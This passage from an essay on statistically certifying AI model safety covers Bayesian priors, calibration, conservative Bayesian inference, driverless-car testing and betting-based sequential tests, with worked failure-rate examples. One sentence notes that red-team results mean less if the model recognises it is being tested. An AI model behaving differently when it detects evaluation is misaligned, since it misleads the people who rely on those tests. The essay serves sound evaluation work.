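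Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach despite these discouraging results because it gives a single probability for the event of interest, such as surviving the next mission, while a confidence bound describes only a parameter. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to language models, with a formula for the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure. The formula weights each subject area by its share of use.

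A posterior can also describe quantities that a simple count cannot. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates how often a model behaves well on its worst prompt in a test set. One run per prompt cannot estimate this rate, because a single failure makes the lowest observed rate zero. With repeated runs on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the posterior gave a 90% probability that the model handled some prompt safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that prompt could get a harmful answer almost every time. Because the posterior changes after each answer, the evaluator can also send the next query to the prompt whose pass rate is most uncertain.

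Bayes' rule can combine a test with other evidence. Suppose a developer's ten earlier models all met the target, so an assessor starts with a 92% probability that the new one does too. A model that meets the target fails once in a million queries, and one that misses it fails once in 10,000. A test of 10,000 queries with no failures is then 2.7 times as likely if the model meets the target, and the probability rises to 97%. If models that miss the target fail only once in 100,000 queries, the same test result is almost as likely from either kind of model, and the probability stays at about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that combining sources of evidence helped, but not dramatically.

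Finally, decisions require probabilities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, gives a rule for release. If the loss from releasing an unsafe model is L times the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one, release has the lower expected loss only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. A regulator who starts at even odds and sets L at 100 therefore needs evidence that favours safety by 100 to 1. A decision that depends on the number of failures should use the posterior average. Under the flat prior, the developer should expect about 100 catastrophic outputs in the next million queries, compared with one at the target rate.

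### Calibrated on average over the prior

These uses all assume that the posterior probabilities are about right. Bayesians often call them "calibrated", but the word has several meanings, and the easiest one to prove is far from what a regulator would want.

If a computer drew millions of failure rates from the flat prior and tested one imaginary model at each rate, about one model in 10,001 would pass all 10,000 queries. Among those that passed, 95% would have a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, as the posterior implies. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* gives a general proof that Bayesian intervals have the stated coverage when we average over the prior. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) shows the same agreement in a simulation of coins. Among the 104,309 coins that gave three heads, the average chance of heads was 0.427, which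 matched the posterior average.

This kind of calibration requires the prior to match the process that produces the failure rates. It also does not hold at every individual failure rate, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out. With a flat prior, the 18 lucky developers, whose models all had a true failure rate of 4 in 10,000, would each be 95% sure of something false. The simulation would not reveal this problem, because it draws its models from the same flat prior.

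Simulation is still useful for finding errors in the computation. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that draws a true value from the prior, generates data from it, computes the posterior and records where the true value falls in it. If the computation is correct, then over many repetitions the true value should fall in each part of the posterior as often as the posterior implies. When the researchers made a posterior three times too narrow, the check exposed the error, and their method estimated that the posterior needed widening by a factor of 3.08.

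The guarantee applies to the average over the whole prior, including models that nobody would build. A sceptic might object that most failure rates under a flat prior are absurd, and ask for a check that uses only the rates that remain plausible after the test. Cai and colleagues examined such a check by drawing the true values from the posterior. In a simple example, even an exactly computed posterior failed it.

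### Certain of one's own calibration

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster must also expect to be calibrated. He considered someone who gives a probability of rain each day after learning what happened on all the days before. The forecaster's beliefs are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability and so cannot commit the forecaster to a set of bets that is certain to lose.

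Anyone may choose which days to test the forecasts on, as long as the decision to include a day uses only information available beforehand. The test might use every day, or only days with a forecast near 30%, or only days that follow rain. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability one to the claim that, if the set of test days goes on forever, the difference between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days on those days shrinks to zero.

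The proof relies on each day's error having an expected value of zero, under the forecaster's own beliefs, given everything known the day before. The errors therefore don't tend to accumulate in one direction, and their average approaches zero as the number of days grows.

Dawid found the result disturbing. Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated, and a sensible one would admit that they might be. But a coherent forecaster gives zero probability to being poorly calibrated, whatever the evidence. If 80% of temperatures turned out to be above the forecaster's median estimates for years, the forecaster would have to regard this as bad luck and still expect half of future temperatures to be above the median. Correcting the forecasts in response would be incoherent unless the original beliefs had already allowed for that correction. The result also conflicts with what Dennis Lindley called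 Cromwell's rule, that we should never give zero probability to something that could happen.

Dawid's solution was to treat one's own beliefs as provisional, like a statistical program that people use until it stops working. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), he describes calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Passing it proves much less than failing it, because failure means that something the forecaster was certain would happen did not happen, and this discredits all of the forecaster's probabilities.

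Joseph Kadane, who commented on the 1982 paper, was less troubled. Coherence requires only that beliefs fit together. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent but will soon be wrong. Kadane also pointed out that the theorem concerns an infinite sequence, so no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts it.

Dawid had doubted that any set of beliefs could guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, showed that every forecasting method is miscalibrated on "typical" sequences, in the topological sense of the word. Such sequences need not be probable, and Belot accepts that the result poses no special problem for a practical statistician. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks coherence alone makes a person's confidence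 rational. The proofs use outcomes that depend on the forecasts, which is a reasonable model of an attacker but not of the weather.

The running example shows how little this kind of calibration can mean for rare events. An assessor with a flat prior gives the first query a 1/2 chance of failing, the second a 1/3 chance if the first passes, and so on down to 1/10,001 for the last. Over 10,000 clean queries, these forecasts add up to about 8.8 expected failures, and none occurred. Yet the gap that Dawid's theorem concerns, between the average forecast and the observed frequency, is less than 0.1 percentage points. Forecasters who always said one in 1,000 or one in a million would also have come within 0.1 percentage points of the observed frequency, although their forecasts differ by a factor of 1,000.

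### A track record for one-in-a-million forecasts

A regulator would prefer a record of calibrated forecasts. Meteorologists have such records, and Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated on the whole. They make forecasts every day and soon learn what happened. Rare events are difficult even for them. *Radar Maxima* (2025) reports a test of a heavy-rain forecasting system on all the forecasts for 2024. The full year provided only limited evidence about rain above 5 millimetres an hour, and less about heavier rain.

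Suppose a developer assigns each new model a one-in-a-million probability of causing a disaster during its time in service. Each model provides one result. By the rule of three, about 3 million models would have to finish their service without a disaster before we could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than the developer claims. At ten models a year, that would take 300,000 years. The models would also have to be similar enough to count as one series, but developers change their methods every few months.

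A forecast about single queries is easier to check, because a popular model answers a million queries in less than a minute. But the results arrive after release, and someone has to notice every catastrophe among them. They also concern one model with one failure rate, so they amount to a longer test of that model and give little evidence about whether the same assessor will be right about the next model.

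Checking the assessor's confidence is more promising. Someone who is 95% sure that each of 20 models meets the target should be right in about 19 cases. If the assessor is really right only 80% of the time, all 20 claims will be true about 1% of the time, so 20 models would be enough to expose a badly overconfident assessor. However, settling each claim would take millions of accurately judged uses, and 20 models are too few to tell whether the assessor is right 95% or 99% of the time.

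For more common misbehaviour, OpenAI has started to collect a record of this kind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how its researchers use a new model to generate replies in past conversations, take the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast, and compare it with the rate after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, the forecast direction of change was correct 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

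OpenAI used about 100,000 public conversations to estimate the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in five models. One event in a sample of that size corresponds to a rate of one in 100,000, which is ten times the target in the running example. At a true rate of about 3 in 100,000, a kind of misbehaviour has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. OpenAI recommends traditional evaluations for severe but very rare risks.

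It is tempting to argue that someone who is well calibrated on common events will also be right about rare ones. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this does not follow. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed).

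Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

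A forecaster can have a nearly perfect record on common events and still be badly wrong about rare ones, because flaws that ruin forecasts of rare events can barely affect forecasts of common ones. Suppose a forecaster's reasoning fails once in 1,000 cases, and the event happens in half of those cases. When the forecaster says 10%, the event happens 10.04% of the time, and it would take about two million forecasts to detect the difference. When the forecaster says one in a million, the event happens about once in 2,000 cases, which is 500 times too often.

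### How far a clean test can move belief

People who disagree about the prior can still agree about the strength of the evidence, which the Bayes factor measures. The Bayes factor is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and the result multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by this factor. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result could change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, within a fixed testing budget. A test has one ceiling for evidence of elevated risk and another for evidence of acceptable risk, and the second is the one that matters for certification.

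For a set of n independent prompts, the most reassuring result is that none produces harm. If the elevated harm rate is u and the acceptable one is s, a clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

[(1 − u)/(1 − s)]^n.

If the elevated rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, a test of 520 prompts can at best multiply the odds of elevated risk by 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still think there was a 43% chance of elevated risk. Rescoring or summarising the same results cannot improve on that limit.

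The formula also gives the harm rate below which a clean test is uninformative. Suppose an evaluator can afford N prompts and wants a clean result to multiply the odds of elevated risk by τ or less. Let r be the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. The elevated rate then has to be above roughly

−ln(τ) / (N(1 − r)).

If the acceptable failure rate is half the elevated one, N clean prompts at least halve the odds of the elevated rate only when that rate is about 1.4/N or higher. This boundary is 1.4 in 100,000 for 100,000 prompts, and 1.4 in 10,000 for the developer's 10,000 queries, which is far above the target. The regulator who requires evidence of 100 to 1 would need 915 clean prompts to distinguish a rate of 1% from half that rate, and about 9.2 million to distinguish a rate of one in a million from half that rate.

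A clean test, with no harmful outputs, can be stronger evidence than a failure. If the higher rate is 1%, it would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so a clean test and a single harmful output both favour the lower rate, and the clean test favours it more strongly. When harm is much rarer, a clean test provides almost no evidence, while one harmful output roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

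Kaur used these formulas to audit eight sets of test prompts. Seven were large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harm. None was large enough for the same to hold at a harm rate of one in 1,000. Kaur also calculated each set's chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 0.5% harm rate and one with a 1% harm rate. That chance ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

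The audit is calculated from the size of each set and assumed harm rates, so it does not measure prompt quality. The sets also have different purposes. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur separately compared two of the sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

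More skilful testing can justify greater confidence that a model is safe. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If their attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the team would also break 85% of safe models, its failure reduces the odds only by a factor of 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer would need a reference model known to be dangerous to measure the success rate against unsafe models. Even a good attack would be less informative if the model recognised the test.

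In the running example, the best case for the developer is a model that never fails, which is certain to pass all 10,000 queries. A model that fails once in a million queries passes them all with probability 0.990. A clean test therefore favours "never" over "one in a million" by a factor of only 1.01, and someone who started at even odds between the two would end with a probability of 50.2% for "never". The same test favours "one in a million" over "one in 1,000" by a factor of about 22,000. It is excellent evidence against a failure rate as high as one in 1,000, but the probability that the model meets the target still depends almost entirely on the prior.

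With the flat prior, a posterior supports this claim: "We started by treating every failure rate as equally likely. Assuming independent queries from the stated population, an unchanged model and a correct judge, we are now 95% sure that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 per query, but only 1% sure that it is below one in a million."

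## Wrong priors and conservative Bayesian inference

The 1% in that last claim depends as much on the flat prior as on the test. An assessor with a different prior could correctly calculate from the same 10,000 clean queries that the model is 99% likely to meet the target.

### Four priors and one clean test

The table gives the probability that the failure rate is below one in a million under four priors. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for people who want to assume little, is a Beta(½, ½) distribution. It puts more weight than the flat prior on rates near 0 and 1. The last two priors put some weight on the hypothesis that the model never fails and spread the rest evenly.

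| Prior | Before testing | After 10,000 clean queries | Clean queries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.0001% | 1% | 3.0 million |
| Jeffreys | 0.06% | 11% | 1.9 million |
| 1% "never fails", 99% flat | 1% | 99% | 1,900 |
| 50% "never fails", 50% flat | 50% | 99.99% | 18 |

Moving 1% of the flat prior's weight to "never fails" raises the answer from 1% to 99%. A model that never fails is certain to pass the test, while a model whose failure rate comes from the flat part has only a 1 in 10,001 chance, because most rates between 0 and 1 are so high that the model would almost certainly fail. Passing the test therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "never fails" by 10,001.

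Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a prior that is pessimistic before testing can still lead to an optimistic conclusion. In the extreme case, an assessor who thinks that a model either never fails or always fails will be certain that it never fails after just one query without a failure.

People often answer worries about the prior by saying that enough data will outweigh it. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives an example where this works. A bag contains 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the others are fair. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the unfair coin is about 91%, and miscounting the coins by two hardly changes this. Even someone who thought the bag held a million coins would be 99.9% sure that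 the coin was unfair after 30 heads, because each head doubles the odds.

Clean queries are much weaker evidence about small failure rates than about large ones. It takes about 693,000 of them to double the odds of "never fails" against "fails once in a million", so a test of 10,000 leaves the relative weights of very small rates almost as they were in the prior. The data outweigh the prior only after millions of queries.

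Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that assessors often choose a complete prior because it is mathematically convenient, and so add unjustified assumptions. This may do no harm when data are plentiful, but with few or no failures the conclusion is very sensitive to those assumptions.

### When the truth has no prior weight

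All four priors give some weight to every possible failure rate, so enough data would correct them. Data cannot correct a prior that gives the true rate zero weight, because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood of the data, and this leaves a weight of zero at zero.

Suppose an assessor considers only two failure rates, one in 1,000 and one in a million, and the true rate is one in 10,000. A typical run of 10,000 queries then contains one failure. That failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1,000, but the 9,999 clean queries favour the lower rate by a factor of about 22,000. Together, they favour the lower rate by a factor of about 22. After 100,000 queries and ten failures, the assessor is almost certain that the rate is one in a million, although the true rate is a hundred times higher.

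The posterior has moved towards the hypothesis that is closest to the truth in a particular sense. If P* is the true distribution of outcomes and P is a hypothesis, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D(P*‖P) = Σ P*(x) ln[P*(x)/P(x)],

summed over the possible outcomes x. With each observation, the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses changes on average by the difference in their divergences, so the one with the smaller divergence wins in the long run. In the example, the divergence per query is 0.00036 for one in a million and 0.00067 for one in 1,000. The winner here is also the more dangerous answer.

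A flat prior over all failure rates avoids this mistake, but it can still exclude the truth. It gives no weight to the possibility that failures come in clusters, or that the judge misses some of them.

The closest hypothesis can be right about ordinary outcomes and badly wrong about extreme ones. Owhadi and colleagues consider someone who assumes that measurements follow a bell curve. As data accumulate, the posterior settles on the curve with the correct average and standard deviation, whatever the real distribution looks like. Under a bell curve, the chance that a measurement is six or more standard deviations from the average is about two in a billion. Under other distributions with the same average and standard deviation, it can be as high as one in 36, about 14 million times higher. Owhadi and colleagues call this comparison "almost perversely extreme", since even a modest sample would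 show that those distributions were not bell curves. A distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails would be much harder to detect.

These examples assume that the posterior settles on the closest hypothesis. The theorems that guarantee this require stronger conditions than those for a correct model, and Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple case where it does not happen. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, both were exactly zero. They then used Bayesian inference to predict y from x, with models of increasing complexity that all assumed the same amount of noise everywhere.

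The best available model predicts that y is zero, and it had substantial prior weight. But as the sample grew, the posterior favoured increasingly complicated models, which predicted badly. The points at exactly zero caused this failure, even though they lie on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise uniform across points, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well. Bayes' rule favours whatever gives the data a high probability, and a mixture of many wrong models can give the data a higher probability than any one of them does.

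They propose raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. An η of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and an η of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by checking how well each value predicts later data from earlier data. In one illustration it chose about 0.4, which would make 10,000 clean queries count as 4,000. But SafeBayes would not help after a test without failures, because an η of 1 always predicts an unbroken run of successes best.

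The evidence for this inconsistency comes from simulations with independent data and one kind of false assumption about noise. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether similar problems occur in real data. In another setting, with a single model of high but finite complexity, the posterior eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than with a correct model.

Owhadi and colleagues proved a more sweeping result, which they call brittleness, for data recorded very precisely on a continuous scale. With such data, we can reach almost any posterior conclusion by altering the prior and its model so slightly that no event's probability changes by more than a tiny amount. Two people with nearly identical models could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same data, however much of it they had.

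This is possible because any exact set of measurements has a tiny probability under every hypothesis. Removing that probability barely changes a hypothesis, but the observed data then have zero probability under it, so it drops out of the posterior. By choosing which hypotheses to change in this way, someone could decide which ones remain.

The theorem shows that such alterations exist, not that an honest assessor is likely to make one by accident. It does not apply when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, so it does not affect a count of passes and failures. It is a greater concern for a developer who models a continuous severity score and extrapolates to catastrophes.

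### The least favourable prior

Owhadi and colleagues proved their result by calculating the highest and lowest posterior values that a set of priors allows. Statisticians who practise robust Bayesian analysis do the same to see how much the choice of prior matters. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) also starts from a set of priors but reports only the least favourable posterior value.

The method grew out of safety assessments such as the one for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of one in 10,000 for the reactor's software-based protection system, and the regulators eventually accepted a claim of one in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident in the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in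 *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this reasoning is justified.

CBI starts with the few beliefs an assessor can defend. Suppose the assessor in the running example is 50% sure that the model never fails, and will not commit to anything else. Every prior that fits this belief puts half its weight on a failure rate of zero and the other half anywhere above zero.

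The next step is to find the prior that gives the lowest posterior probability to the claim that the failure rate is at most e, here one in a million. Any weight between zero and e would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. Weight far above e would shrink quickly as tests produced no failures. The worst prior therefore puts the whole second half of its weight just above e, where a model that misses the target is most likely to pass the test.

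Bayes' rule then gives the guaranteed posterior after n clean queries:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − e)^n).

After 10,000 clean queries this is 50.25%, so the test has added 0.25 percentage points. After 3 million it is about 95%. The fourth prior in the table also put half its weight on "never fails", but it gave 99.99% after 10,000 queries. The whole difference comes from spreading the other half evenly, an assumption this assessor never stated.

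An assessor who starts 90% sure that the model never fails needs about 750,000 failure-free queries to reach 95% confidence, and one who starts 10% sure needs about 5.1 million. Conservative Bayesian inference can therefore require more or fewer queries than the 3.0 million the classical bound requires.

The same 50% belief that a model never fails also supports a claim about future use. Strigini and Povyakalo looked for the lowest probability that a system will survive a given number of further demands. After 10,000 clean queries, the guaranteed chance of passing another 10,000 is 83%, compared with 50% under a flat prior. For another million queries, the guarantee is 52%, compared with 1%. It never falls below 50%, however many queries follow, because a model that never fails is safe at any volume of use. This makes the guarantee attractive for a system that answers billions of queries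 a day.

The worst prior depends on the question. Suppose the developer asks how many failures to expect in the next million queries. If the model does fail sometimes, the most harmful possibility is a rate of about 1.3 in 10,000, which is low enough to have a fair chance of passing the test but high enough to do damage afterwards. With half the weight on that rate and half on "never fails", the developer should expect about 28 catastrophic outputs. The worst prior for the earlier question, which puts the first half at one in a million instead, would give only 0.5. Conversely, using the 1.3-in-10,000 prior to calculate confidence in the target would give 78% instead of 50.25%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that swapping worst-case priors in this way produces optimistic errors.

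If an assessor gives no weight to the possibility that a system never fails, CBI cannot support any claim stricter than the one the assessor started with. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than 5 times in 10,000 demands. Before testing, the expert can guarantee only that the chance of failure on the next demand is below about 1%. After 50 demands without a failure, that bound improves to 5.7 in 10,000. It can never fall below 5 in 10,000, even after a billion, because the expert has not specified how their belief is distributed below that figure.

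### Driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to the question that RAND had studied, of how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They imagined a company that aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than that. Let ε be this engineering goal, θ the assessor's confidence before road testing that the cars meet it, and b the human death rate per mile. After n miles without a death, the guaranteed probability that the cars are at least as safe as people is

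θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles if the assessor starts 90% confident and 476 million if the assessor starts 10% confident. The classical figure is 275 million.

One death changes the comparison. In an example from a 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues, the classical method then needs 243 million miles to support a certain claim at 95% confidence, a flat prior needs 1.15 billion, and CBI, starting from 90% confidence, needs 3.9 billion. CBI needs the most because the assessor has said only that a good car's death rate lies between one in a million billion miles and the engineering goal. Under the worst prior, every good car is at the bottom of this range, where one death would be extremely unlikely. If the range extended down to zero, a single death would permanently reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. In the running example,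 the assessor's guaranteed confidence would also fall permanently to zero after one catastrophic output.

The 2020 paper also considers software updates. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. In the worst case, the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. A very long clean record for the old version makes this case more credible, so beyond a certain point, extra clean miles on the old version increase the testing that the new one needs. AI developers face the same question whenever they retrain a model.

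### Doubts about the tests and the records

The calculations so far treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow the assessor to doubt that independence. Their model has a second unknown, the probability that one failure will be followed by another. At one extreme, the first result determines all the rest. A system with a failure rate of one in a million would then pass every test in a series of any length with probability 0.999999.

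Under these conditions, clean results at first raise the guaranteed confidence but eventually lower it towards zero. If the assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the system never fails, a longer clean run is less likely even for a very reliable system with independent failures, while a less reliable system with perfectly correlated results is as likely to pass a long run as a short one. In one example with 100,000 clean tests and a target failure rate of one in 100,000, the 99% bound on the failure rate was 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests were independent. Assigning a 0.35% probability to positive correlation raised the bound to one in ten.

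The possibility that the system never fails prevents this collapse, but confidence still has a ceiling of

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ),

where θ is the prior belief that the system never fails, b is the claimed limit on the failure rate, and φ is the prior belief that results are positively correlated. In the running example, an assessor who is 50% sure that the model never fails and gives a 5% chance to positive correlation can never guarantee more than 91%. To have any hope of reaching 95%, they would need to reduce that 5% to about 2.6% with some other kind of evidence.

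This pessimism has practical causes, since the test cases might all be easy or the judge might be unable to recognise the failures that matter. Salako and Zhao found that a few early failures in a test can eventually produce more confidence than no failures at all, because they rule out the possibility that every result must be the same.

Operational records can also mislead assessors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Some logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind. The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures.

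After one failure, a more detailed log can make it much harder to regain confidence. An assessor with the less detailed log can return to 95% confidence after enough further successes. An assessor who knows that the failure was a false alarm may never do so if their only belief about the lowest possible error rate is for both types of error combined. Under the worst prior consistent with that belief, a good monitor never raises false alarms, so a single false alarm rules out every good monitor. If the assessor can also defend a minimum rate for each type of error, they can regain 95% confidence, but it may take about a thousand times more successes than with the less detailed log.

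Discarding information has therefore made a supposedly conservative method more optimistic. Salako and Muhammad give the same explanation for an earlier comparison by Popov, in which CBI was sometimes less cautious than an analysis that kept track of a car's operating modes. CBI's guarantee covers only priors used with the same evidence and statistical model. When the type of failure is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest confidence. A developer whose records lump together different kinds of catastrophic output would need to do the same.

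### Are the bounds too weak to use?

Bishop and colleagues themselves thought bounds based only on prior beliefs were too conservative to be useful. Even with evidence, the bounds can be very conservative. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops a general method for finding the worst prior when an assessor has divided the possible failure rates into ranges and given a probability to each.

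With a complete flat prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. If only the prior's total weight in each of three ranges is kept, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands to reach the same conclusion. For two claims about longer periods of use, the complete prior again requires 4,602, and the partial one requires up to 52,000. An assessor who accepts the flat prior's exact shape can therefore skip roughly nine-tenths of the testing. As the ranges become narrower, the CBI result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

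CBI uses the worst prior consistent with what the assessor has said, even if nobody believes it. In the running example, this prior implies that every model that fails at all fails just over once in a million queries, which would be an odd coincidence. An assessor who finds that absurd can state the reason as a further constraint on the prior.

Suppose experience with similar models suggests that those with a serious flaw usually fail often. The assessor might then be 50% sure that the model never fails and 40% sure that it fails at least once per 1,000 queries on average, while the remaining 10% could fall on any failure rate. After 10,000 clean queries, the 40% shrinks to almost nothing, and the guaranteed probability of meeting the target rises from 50.25% to 83%. To guarantee 95%, the assessor would have to reduce the remaining 10% to about 2.7%. The developer therefore at least knows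 to investigate whether flawed models can fail rarely enough to pass the test.

The bounds are also more useful for modest targets. If an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 830 tests without a failure to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 1,000. The classical method needs about 3,000.

### Does the belief carry the conclusion?

For very strict targets, the bigger worry is that nearly all the confidence comes from the assessor's initial opinion. Someone who begins 90% sure that the model never fails is guaranteed 90.1% confidence in the target after 10,000 queries without a failure. Someone who begins 95% sure could claim 95% confidence without running any tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledge that for ultra-high reliability, the stated beliefs must strongly influence the result. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called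 justifying such strong beliefs "an unsolved problem".

CBI makes the belief visible but does not solve this problem. A reviewer can challenge "we were 90% sure beforehand" more easily than the shape of a probability curve that someone chose for convenience. Bishop and colleagues also argue that some beliefs are easier to defend than others. Experts are poor at estimating very small probabilities, but they might reasonably say that a simple, thoroughly verified system has a good chance of containing no faults.

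Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for such a belief. A company's earlier products, made in the same way, may have turned out to be free of faults, or its checks may be known to catch a high percentage of them. Both have a weakness, because nobody can be certain that a past product had no faults, only that it survived extensive scrutiny and use. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore allow the assessor to replace "never fails" with "fails extremely rarely". In the running example, this requires only slightly more testing. An assessor who is 50% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million needs 2.97 million clean queries to reach 95%, compared with 2.94 million for one who is 50% sure that it is zero.

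For a language model, even the weaker belief is hard to support. Zhao and colleagues based their 90% confidence in driverless cars on simple safety systems that could stop the car without machine learning and that engineers could verify by conventional methods. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can produce a huge range of outputs, and no simple program can recognise every dangerous one. A developer might have better grounds for confidence about a narrow harm that a simple mechanism can block, such as an agent making a payment without approval.

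## Betting: testing a safety claim by playing against it

A developer who cannot defend any prior belief about a model can still test a safety claim by betting against it at the odds the claim implies. The developer may check the results as often as they like.

### The rules of the game

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built game-theoretic probability on a game with three players. In each round, Forecaster states probabilities for the next outcome, Sceptic bets at the corresponding odds, and Reality announces the outcome. In a safety test, Forecaster's odds come from the safety claim, the tester plays Sceptic, and the model's answers settle the bets.

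A bet lists a payoff for each possible outcome, none of them negative, and its price is its expected value at Forecaster's odds. Sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and carries it from round to round, so wealth after n rounds is

W = B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ,

where each B is that round's payoff per unit of wealth. If Forecaster's probabilities are right, every B has an expected value of 1, even though Sceptic chooses each bet after seeing all the earlier outcomes.

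Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, gives the principle that turns this game into a statistical test. The more money Sceptic ends with, the more the bets discredit Forecaster, provided that Sceptic never risks more than the starting capital. Sceptic cannot borrow to keep playing after a loss, or claim credit for an earlier peak if later bets lost the money. A tester who plays several games against the same claim has to add up the results. If a developer starts 20 games with 1 unit each, reaches 20 in one and loses everything in the others, the final total equals the total stake, which is no evidence against the claim.

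Neither Forecaster nor Sceptic needs to plan their moves in advance. Classical sequential statistics lets a researcher stop early under a rule chosen at the outset. Shafer wants to allow what he calls optional continuation, in which researchers look at their first results and then decide whether to collect more, perhaps with an experiment nobody had thought of before. AI testers often work this way, and the game permits it because each bet only has to be fair when Sceptic makes it.

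### Ville's inequality

Statisticians call Sceptic's wealth in a game against one exact set of probabilities a test martingale. It starts at 1, never falls below zero, and has an expected value after the next round equal to its present value, if those probabilities are correct. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the idea to Jean Ville, who proved in 1939 that under correct probabilities

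P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, someone betting against a true claim has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 into 20.

To see why, suppose Sceptic plans to stop on reaching 20. No stopping rule can make a fair game favourable, so Sceptic's expected final wealth is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were greater than one in 20, those wins alone would raise the expected wealth above 1.

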